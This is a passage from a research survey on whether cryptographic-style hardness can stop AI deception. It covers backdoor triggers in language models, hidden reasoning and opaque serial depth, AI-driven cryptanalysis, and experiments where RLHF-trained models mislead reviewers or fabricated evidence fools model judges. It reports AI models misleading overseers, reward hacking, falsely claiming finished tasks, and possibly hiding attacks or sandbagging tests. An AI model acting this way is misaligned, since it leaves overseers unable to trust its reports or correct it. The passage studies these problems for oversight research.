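Kaneko's argument about backdoors in language models concerns this answers-only case. An attacker wants a model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret condition V, and trains it on examples that pair those inputs with the bad response and other inputs with a normal one. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through these responses. The attacker may choose the distribution of inputs, but the model must later work on inputs from that distribution, and the attacker can't edit the weights or rig the random numbers.

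Suppose this works, and the model fails to misbehave on a share ε₁ of triggers and misbehaves by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs. The model then gives a rule h for recognising triggers, which is to run it on x and see whether it misbehaves. This rule satisfies

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀),

so the attacker's training procedure has learned V from labelled examples in Valiant's sense. Both kinds of error matter, because a model that misbehaved on every input would never miss a trigger but wouldn't have learned V.

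Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient attacker can install it through labels. If an attacker can install V, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover V about as accurately. A better method may let the defender use fewer examples.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the model's input, a defender who can see the whole input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the argument above applies. Planted cryptographic backdoors avoid the problem because the attacker writes the secret into the weights, rigs the random numbers used in training or chooses the function directly.

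Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the learnable condition, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard condition, the attacker multiplied each number by the secret weight for its position, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

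| Model | Learnable: attacker | Learnable: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were near chance on the learnable condition too, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard condition, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule.

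The hard condition resembles a lattice problem that cryptographers use, but 16 numbers are far too few for cryptographic security. Gradient descent fails on this condition for the same reason it fails on large parities. In the experiment, then, two sides using the same kind of training both fail, but a defender using another method might do better.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88.

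### What the defender needs

The defender needs a source of example triggers. If the condition is that the input contains a particular random password, a model can easily learn it from examples, and so could a defender who had some. A defender with no examples would have to guess the password, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

Another of Kaneko's experiments measured how much this matters. The model misbehaved only if the input contained all of k secret phrases, with k from 1 to 10. When the defender was given correctly labelled examples, it needed about as many as the attacker did. Kaneko then had the defender find likely triggers with an existing search method and label them by watching what the model did. This worked equally well for one or two phrases, but took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. For ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

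Defenders may sometimes find part of a trigger without examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that does this from the weights, without running the model. The method's top candidate from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens is often a piece of the trigger phrase. However, an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

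Kaneko's result is about recovering a condition, which is different from detecting a backdoor, removing it or producing a trigger. A defender who recovered the condition in Christiano's RSA-2048 example could block the factors if they appeared in an input, but couldn't produce them for a test.

This example also shows that a trigger can be hard to find even though its condition is easy to learn and takes one multiplication to check. Hardness of learning doesn't rule out such a condition, but something in ordinary training would still have to link it to misbehaviour.

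### Behaviour that nobody intended

Kaneko's attacker starts with V and labels examples to match it. In ordinary training, nobody chooses a V, and the labels contain no examples of the hidden misbehaviour because developers would penalise any they saw.

The first half of the argument partly applies to ordinary training. If training can't find a particular hard function from thousands of correct labels, it is very unlikely to find that function with none. However, an accidental backdoor could depend on any condition that happened to separate training from later use, and theorems about learning a fixed V don't rule out training finding one.

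The second half of the proof applies less well to a condition that arises by accident. In the proof, the defender repeats the training and recovers V, because V was fixed beforehand. An accidental condition might depend on the random numbers used in training, so a second run with new ones could produce a model with a different condition or none. Reusing the original random numbers could only reproduce the model the developers already have. They would still lack the inputs that trigger the misbehaviour, and may not recognise the misbehaviour when they see it.

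The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled cryptographic function in its impossibility theorem. The looser, unintended scrambling it warns of could make a condition hard for people to find but not cryptographically hard, so better tools might still uncover it.

Adversarial training could favour triggers that are hard to find, because any that survive it will be the ones the search can't find. But it can only select among behaviours that training has already produced, and it gives gradient descent no signal pointing towards a cryptographic function. The parity experiments suggest that if a hidden condition did begin to form, the error might not reveal it, though a record of the training might.

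### Using cryptography without learning it

A capable AI might learn arithmetic, programming and the published literature through ordinary training, and later decide on its own to make its behaviour depend on a cryptographic check. Kaneko's theorem wouldn't apply, because the condition would come from the AI's own reasoning rather than from labels. The AI may not need much expertise to do this. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents with tools can use published cryptography without specialist knowledge.

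An overseer would have a better chance of noticing this if the AI had to write out its reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) study how much a model can compute without writing anything down. A standard language model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces each token (a word or piece of a word), so a longer chain of operations has to pass through the text it writes. They calculate that this limit is at most 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, even with the longest input it accepts.

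This is only an upper bound, so a shorter check might not be visible. Circuits can multiply large numbers in very few layers by doing most of the work in parallel, so checking a pair of factors could fit within the limit. This doesn't establish whether training would find weights that do it. If the overseer logged tool calls, an AI that used a tool for the check would leave a record. A plan to use cryptography might also appear in the AI's written reasoning, but only if that reasoning was honest.

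*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, finds that a related measure has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years, but new designs could change that. In Gemma 3 27B, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound. In a recurrent model, which passes its internal state from one token to the next, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text, leaving much more room for reasoning the overseer never sees.

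## Have AI systems weakened the hardness assumptions that cryptography rests on?

In 2026 AI systems found a much faster attack on a candidate signature scheme, refuted three well-known hardness assumptions, and found undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use. The lattice problems behind the newest standards have held up so far. These results bear on premise 3, that misleading evidence is, and will remain, hard for this AI to find, because a scheme's security level falls whenever somebody finds a better attack.

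Researchers had attacked lattice cryptography with machine learning before. In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network called SALSA to find the secret list of numbers in Regev's equations with small errors. It recovered lists of up to 128 entries, nearly all of them zero. The following year a successor, PICANTE, recovered lists of 350 entries, with up to 60 of them non-zero. The secret lists in real lattice systems are longer and contain far fewer zeros.

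In that work the network had to learn the function from examples, which gradient descent does badly when the function is cryptographic. The systems of 2026 work more like human researchers. They read the literature, propose an attack, write programs to test it and try again. Theorems about the limits of learning from examples don't apply to them, because they aren't trying to learn the secret function that way.

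### A signature scheme and some shortened ciphers

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a competition held by NIST, the American agency that sets cryptographic standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster way to recover a HAWK key.

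For the smallest size, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. One of the AI agents had already rejected the key idea as infeasible when another got it to work.

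HAWK's designers offered HAWK-256 as a target for attackers and proposed two larger sizes, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, for use. Anthropic considers the larger sizes still impractical to attack. The work needed to break HAWK still grows exponentially with key size, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected. The need for longer keys removes much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency, and makes it a much weaker candidate for a standard. HAWK had not been deployed, so no systems needed repair.

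The July report also covered AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 encrypts a message in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the cipher's safety margin, and Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a million years at 10^18 messages a second.

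Mythos did better against ciphers that fewer people have studied. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within hours on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. The full versions of both ciphers are safe from these attacks.

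At first the model wouldn't seriously try to attack AES. It reported finding nothing on five, six or seven rounds "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher then sent a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas, and some days later it had the improved attack on seven rounds. Failed searches are much of the evidence for any hardness assumption, and the model's first search failed mainly because it gave up early. An overseer who asks an AI to test a barrier should therefore treat "I found nothing" as weak evidence that the barrier holds, even if the AI is honest.

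The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone can pick a random key and see whether the HAWK attack recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in what Mythos had found in a week. Models also produce convincing but wrong results, so people may learn late, or not at all, that a security level has fallen.

HAWK suffered more than AES partly because it is a public-key system, which needs mathematical structure that an attacker can try to exploit. The structure must be one-way but still reversible by the owner of the key, and people have found only a few that qualify. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, both sides share a key, and the scrambling can be as messy as the designers like. They can also add rounds if they are worried.

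An overseer can often avoid the riskier hardness assumptions, such as those about lattices, factoring or elliptic curves. A camera and a checker that share a secret key can authenticate footage with symmetric methods. If outsiders also need to check the footage, the camera can sign it using a scheme whose security depends only on hash functions. NIST has standardised one such scheme, though its signatures are large.

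A good assumption doesn't protect a badly designed system, though. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, August 2026) describes AI agents that propose attacks in bulk and keep only those that pass exact tests. The agents broke eight published constructions, under settings or against claims that the designers had stated. One was a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope, and the attack let the sender claim that the envelope contained any message. Another was a voting protocol, and the attack stopped coerced voters from hiding how they had voted. The agents found no attack on three other targets.

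According to Olejnik and Naskrecki, every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". The attackers bypassed the hard problem without solving it, which is how premise 4 fails. AI is well suited to searching for mistakes that allow this, because the search rewards patience and each candidate is easy to test.

### Three refuted conjectures

On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions that theorists had long used to argue that many ordinary problems can't be solved much faster than with known methods. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two theorists simplified and strengthened it.

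The first assumption concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps on a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent by any fixed amount. The second is the same assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent is 3. The new methods lower these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

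For a list of a billion numbers, n² is about 1.017 times n^1.9992, so the new method would save 1.6 per cent of the work. This ignores constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower than the old one. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new method to halve the work. For a network of a billion points, finding shortest routes would take about 1 per cent less work.

Later in October, Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The paper's algorithm has a running time whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows. It also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem than deciding whether one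 exists. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so it could be true even if ETH is false.

An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. OpenAI announced a similar result from its own model on 26 October. A simpler refutation appeared within a month, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

None of this helps anyone solve a formula of practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm does no better than trying every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

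The refutation did more damage to the many theorems showing that some problem needs exponential time if ETH is true. Their proofs are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to believe that the problems are hard. The problems may still be hard, but that now needs a different argument. If an overseer's safety case cited such a theorem, nobody would have broken the barrier, but the safety case would no longer give a reason to expect it to last.

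Cryptographers soon applied the result to their own systems. Much of the security of the web depends on elliptic curves. A user picks a secret number, adds a point on the curve to itself that many times and publishes the result. An attacker has to recover the secret number from the two points. For P-256, a common standard curve, the best general method has needed about 2^128 steps.

kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that a group in Bochum, Germany, published an algorithm in late October that builds on the ETH refutations. For curves over b-bit prime fields, its expected time is

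2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))).

The older methods have an exponent proportional to b, and the new method divides it by (log b)^(1/4). With logarithms to base 2, that divisor is about 1.7 when b is 256 and reaches 2 only when b is 65,536. The O can also hide a constant large enough to cancel the gain at any size in use. The Bochum group does not estimate how much computation an attack on P-256 would take, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way.

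Similar reasoning applies to some lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) is a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting. It concludes that such an attack would become useful only at "astronomical" sizes.

### Four papers about lattices

On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that included false claims about RSA, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that results in three of them support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on the type of lattice behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards: ML-DSA, a signature scheme, and ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large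 network company.

These standards save space by building their lattices from k components with a regular algebraic structure, each of size n. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the results early, gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential. Without the poly(k) factor, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

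However, the omitted factors are enormous. The group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, so the older attacks are much better. The attack also gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the results don't break lattice cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

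The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. The attack doesn't affect lattices without the extra structure, to which the average-case guarantees of Ajtai and Regev apply. Designers had used the structure to get smaller keys, accepting some risk, and this attack exploited it, as the attack on HAWK did.

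### The December warnings

On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, and told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, and Tsai quotes their assessment that it posed "no immediate threat".

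Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in their joint statement. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can remove them from the affected systems. They are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or give the cost of an attack, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

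Both companies appear to consider the problem serious. They now intend to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. American and British authorities had set a goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

Press reports go further. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said an attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer. The severity is unknown. Cloudflare's head had given a much broader warning, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. kjfriedo speculates that the Bochum algorithm may explain why the NSA is keeping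 only curves larger than P-256, but the algorithm has no known advantage at that size, so it is a poor explanation for an urgent warning.

According to the *Times*, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October. If so, some system's published security level was too high for at least a month, and nearly everyone who relied on it had no way to know. In this case, people had asked the models to look for weaknesses and then reported what the models found. An AI that discovered an attack during other work could conceal it. Its overseer would go on trusting forged signatures because they would pass verification.

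### How much did each result change?

Reducing the work an attack requires can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how far the attack was from being practical.

| Kind of change | Example | What changed | Use to a forger now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-factor gain | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times less work | None: the attack needs 2^105 chosen messages |
| Lost security margin | HAWK-256 | 2^64 steps fell to 2^38 | None: nobody uses HAWK |
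| Refuted conjecture | 3SUM | The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 | None |
| Refuted conjecture | ETH | 3-SAT takes less than exponential time | None: no gain on any formula a computer could hold |
| New asymptotic attack | Structured lattices | A quantum attack in n^(log n) time for fixed k | None: over 2^1000 quantum operations |
| Practical break | Eight published constructions | Each failed at its designers' own settings or claims | Possible wherever someone relies on one |
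| Undisclosed | Some cryptography in use | Withheld | Unknown outside a small group |

The refuted conjectures may matter more than they appear to in the table. Within a month, people had simplified one of the proofs and applied its idea to elliptic curves and lattices. None of this produced a usable attack, but cryptographers can no longer rely on the exponents they had assumed. The constant-factor gain on AES, by contrast, continues a long series of attacks on versions with fewer rounds, and the full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked.

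The barrier is weaker than it looked at the start of 2026 for a camera that signs its frames with an older public-key scheme, but about as strong as before for one that uses a post-quantum standard or a symmetric method.

### How cryptographers decide what to trust

Cryptographers can't prove that their problems are hard, so they have developed ways of deciding which unproved assumptions to rely on. In 2003 Moni Naor proposed ranking assumptions by how easily someone could show they were false. For a falsifiable assumption, a referee can generate random challenges that someone could solve if the assumption were false, and can efficiently check the solutions. To test the assumption that factoring is hard, for example, the referee multiplies two random primes and publishes the product. Anyone who regularly returns the factors has refuted the assumption.

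Some assumptions don't fit this pattern, such as the assumption that anyone who can produce a certain pair of related numbers must know the secret that relates them. To refute it, a critic would have to present a program that produces the pair without knowing the secret, and no simple check can establish that the program doesn't know it. Cryptographers use assumptions like this but prefer to avoid them.

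Public challenges test whether hardness assumptions hold. ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame* lists 29 elliptic curves and the number of operations a standard attack on each would take. They include a warm-up that takes 2^18 operations, a 1997 challenge that takes 2^65 and remains unsolved, and P-256, which takes 2^128. Cryptographers can use each solved challenge to measure what attackers can do, and the gap between the hardest solved curve and the curves in use to estimate how much warning they might get. The recent factoring of the 260- and 270-digit RSA challenge numbers served the same purpose.

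A challenge reveals only the attacks that people choose to use on it. Someone who wanted to exploit a weakness in P-256 would not claim the prize, and the companies have so far not used their undisclosed findings to claim it either.

Cryptographers therefore also leave a margin, choosing keys for which the best known attack would take far more computation than anyone has. Suppose a scheme has 128 bits of security and an attacker's machine does 10^18 steps a second. If a new attack removes 26 bits, the amount HAWK-256 lost, the attacker still needs about 160,000 years. If it instead halves the exponent, leaving 64 bits, the attacker needs 18 seconds. A margin therefore protects much better against a fixed loss than against a proportional one. Users can respond to either by choosing a longer key, which adds relatively little work for them.

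Finally, they combine schemes. ML-KEM usually runs alongside an older algorithm, typically one based on an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both. As with the vault's many sensors, this helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. The ETH refutation led to new algorithms for elliptic curves and structured lattices, the two kinds of problem these pairs combine. Neither algorithm is practical, but before October few people would have expected one theorem to affect both problems.

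The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends such combinations, the highest security level that each application can support, and systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this ability agility and treats it as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. The group also asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent. AI would then help build confidence in cryptographic systems as well as attack them. NIST's competitions already work this way on a smaller scale. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke one earlier candidate, SIKE, before it became a standard.

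### Does the deception barrier pass the same tests?

The assumption that misleading evidence is hard to find can be tested in this way only if it is falsifiable, and in some cases it is. The overseer could take the diamond out of the SmartVault, tell an AI to produce footage that shows it in place, and see whether the footage passes the usual checks. If it does, the assumption is false for that vault and those checks.

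This works only because the overseer knows that the diamond is gone. Someone whose signature is forged can recognise that they never signed the message, but a successful lie about an unfamiliar plan looks like a true report. Nobody could therefore tell that the barrier had failed in the cases where an overseer needs it most. The assumption also has no fixed statement, because "evidence that passes the overseer's checks" changes with the overseer, the subject and how tired people are that day, whereas factoring has the same definition for everyone.

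Cryptographers try to break challenges because they want the credit, but an AI trying to get its overseer to trust a weak check would do better to fail the test on purpose. Testing with a different attacker, or with people who have a reason to win, avoids this problem but measures only what those attackers can do.

Nobody has built a list for misleading evidence like the list of elliptic curves, and it isn't obvious how to. Such a list needs a size that anyone can increase and a formula for how fast the work grows with that size. Report length isn't a suitable size, because a longer report gives a liar more places to put a false statement and gives the overseer more to read. Without a formula, an overseer can't extrapolate from small tests to important cases.

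An overseer can set a safety margin for cryptography but not for people's resistance to deception. If a new attack halves the strength of a signature, the overseer can measure the loss and double the key length. The overseer can't do the same when a new model is better at misleading people, because there is no estimate of how much work misleading them took before. Training people or giving them more time may help, but nobody can quantify by how much.

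Of cryptographers' habits, combining different kinds of evidence is the easiest for overseers to copy. A vault could have a camera that signs its footage, a scale under the pedestal and a guard who looks in without warning. A deceiver would have to defeat all three, unless a common cause could make them fail together. A single AI with access to the building, the sensor data and the guard's schedule could be such a cause, so the overseer should keep at least one check out of its reach.

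Replacing a weak check quickly would also help, though less than it does in cryptography. Little is lost if a camera gets a new signature scheme before anyone can forge the old one, because the overseer checks each frame when it arrives. But the public warning in December came after the models had found the weaknesses. An overseer who learned just as late that a check had failed could replace it, but would also have to review every decision that had depended on it.

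## How hard has it been in practice to find evidence that misleads?

Forging a digital signature takes an enormous search, but most overseers are people or AI models that judge a claim by reading about it. According to Premise 4 of the hardness argument, a deceiver has no easier way to mislead them, and experiments can test this. If misleading evidence turns out to be easy to find, the reason may be that it is so common that almost any attempt finds some, that the overseer's check is weak, or that feedback guides the search, as the clicks did for the lock with forty dials. The reason matters because an overseer can strengthen a check or withhold feedback, but can't do much about an abundance of convincing falsehoods.

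### Training on people's approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects people's ability to recognise a model's wrong answers when nobody has instructed the model to mislead them.

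The researchers used small models of about 7 billion parameters. For one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The researchers trained one version of this model on ratings of similar arguments and another on ratings of ordinary chatbot replies.

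For the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, which they could check by running their own tests. There were too few human ratings of programs to learn from, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This was close to what the students did, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

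| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | Mistaken judgements overall, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, ratings of chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly got better at either task, but reviewers accepted many more of their wrong answers. In one case, the program a model wrote after training passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, down from 58.3 per cent for its earlier attempt, but it still passed every test its reviewer wrote.

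The check on the passages was weak because a typical passage was nearly 4,000 words long, too much to read in three minutes. But it was just as weak before training, so it doesn't explain why reviewers accepted more wrong answers afterwards. The best evidence about the cause is that this increase was much smaller in another version of the experiment, where training rewarded answers for being correct. The feedback therefore seems to have guided the models towards errors that people miss, and training used only 8,525 questions about passages and 2,165 programming problems.

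Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model with a planted backdoor, but on these models it did little better than chance.

Newer work has found the same pattern with an AI in place of the human reviewer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model approved its solutions. As training went on, the weaker model approved more solutions, but fewer of them were correct.

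### Persuasion without practice

A capable model may be able to mislead people without any training against its overseer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had an AI argue for an answer they assigned to it. In one experiment, each session ended with a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. When the AI only stated the wrong answer, 17 per cent of participants switched to it, compared with 42 per cent when it could discuss the question for up to five minutes.

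Before that question, each participant had consulted the same AI about four other questions. Among participants who learned the right answer after each one, an AI that had been wrong all four times persuaded 21 per cent, while one that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent. Among those who never learned the right answers, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48 per cent and the one that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

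The search was clearly easy here, because the AI made up its arguments on the spot, with only the participant's side of the conversation as feedback. But the check was also weak by design, because the researchers had picked questions that people usually find difficult and told participants not to look anything up. An overseer with a reference book, or one who regularly found out which advice had been right, would be much harder to mislead.

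### Fabricated evidence

Developers also use language models to oversee other models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,800 false claims on subjects such as health, technology and sport, and asked language models to rate their belief in each one from 1 to 5. The models rejected most of the claims when shown them without evidence. When the researchers added fabricated supporting evidence written by another model, the scores rose by an average of 93 per cent.

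For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average score was 1.94 without evidence. The writer's first drafts of the evidence lowered it slightly, to 1.72. One round of revision in response to feedback raised it to 3.57, and two more rounds raised it to 3.91. The writer therefore needed feedback, but one round produced most of the increase.

The model that wrote the evidence also reviewed it, with no feedback from the models under test, and the evidence misled models from several companies. A deceptive AI might therefore be able to refine its evidence using a substitute for its overseer, without ever querying the real one.

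The models had to judge the evidence as it stood, so their check on it was weak. More reasoning didn't strengthen that check. One model, Qwen-turbo, gave false claims scores 23.1 per cent higher when it reasoned before answering, perhaps because it worked out the implications of the evidence without questioning it. Human experts who read the fabricated evidence also considered 89.5 per cent of it credible. GPT-5 changed its advice on 29 per cent of 800 practical questions after reading such evidence, so the effect was not limited to stated beliefs.

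Wan and colleagues tested a defence in which another model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about what the evidence seems designed to make the reader believe. The warnings lowered belief in the false claims by 8.4 to 40.9 per cent, depending on the models. The most effective warnings came from the model that had written the evidence. With these, GPT-5's belief score for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, which reversed a little over half the rise the evidence had caused.

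It is less clear that the defence can distinguish honest evidence from fabricated evidence. The researchers confirmed that a model could identify what the fabrications were meant to support, but true evidence is also meant to support something. A warning that made readers doubt everything would score just as well on a test set containing only false claims.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

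The checks in these experiments had obvious limits, but even a very strong judge can be misled. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. These programs won by leading KataGo into positions that it badly misjudged, not by playing Go well.

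The attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and they needed much less computation than KataGo's training had taken. Feedback guided their search for a weakness. Without that feedback, a player would probably never have noticed the weakness, since KataGo evaluates ordinary positions very well. But the search had to succeed only once, because human experts could then learn the method, and they used it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. The method also worked on other superhuman programs that the attackers had never trained against.

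The weakness has been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo whose training included games against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

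Go should be one of the easier subjects to build a reliable judge for, because the rules determine who has won and a program can practise without limit. An overseer who reads reports about a factory has neither advantage.

### Which errors survive review?

Evidence can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do alignment research without trying to sabotage it. They argue that if developers train these systems to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

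Suppose a model's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 82 of the 100. If training removes the errors they caught, 9 of each kind remain, and reviewers catch only half of those. After another round, about one obvious error and eight subtle ones remain, and reviewers catch 18 per cent of them. The work now has far fewer errors, but a review that finds none is much weaker evidence that none remain.

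In this example, the number of errors that get past the reviewers also falls, from 18 to about 7. Wen and colleagues measured a worse outcome, in which the models gave about as many wrong answers after training as before, but reviewers accepted more of them. Training must therefore have changed the errors as well as filtering them.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement. They accept that human research also contains errors, and that people can still catch many of the mistakes current models make. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of attempts. Anyone can discover these false reports by running the code, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about work that has no such test. AI-written attacks on ciphers raise the same problem, since models produce results that only look right more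 readily than correct ones.

In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance to find their mistake if they conclude that a dangerous system is safe to deploy.

### Does an opponent help the judge?

All of these overseers heard only one side. In a debate, a second AI tries to expose the falsehood. Theorems about ideal debaters can't show how well this works with ordinary judges. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When weaker language models were the judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

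The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked each quotation against the text, so they could not fake quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the story themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from access to evidence rather than better checking.

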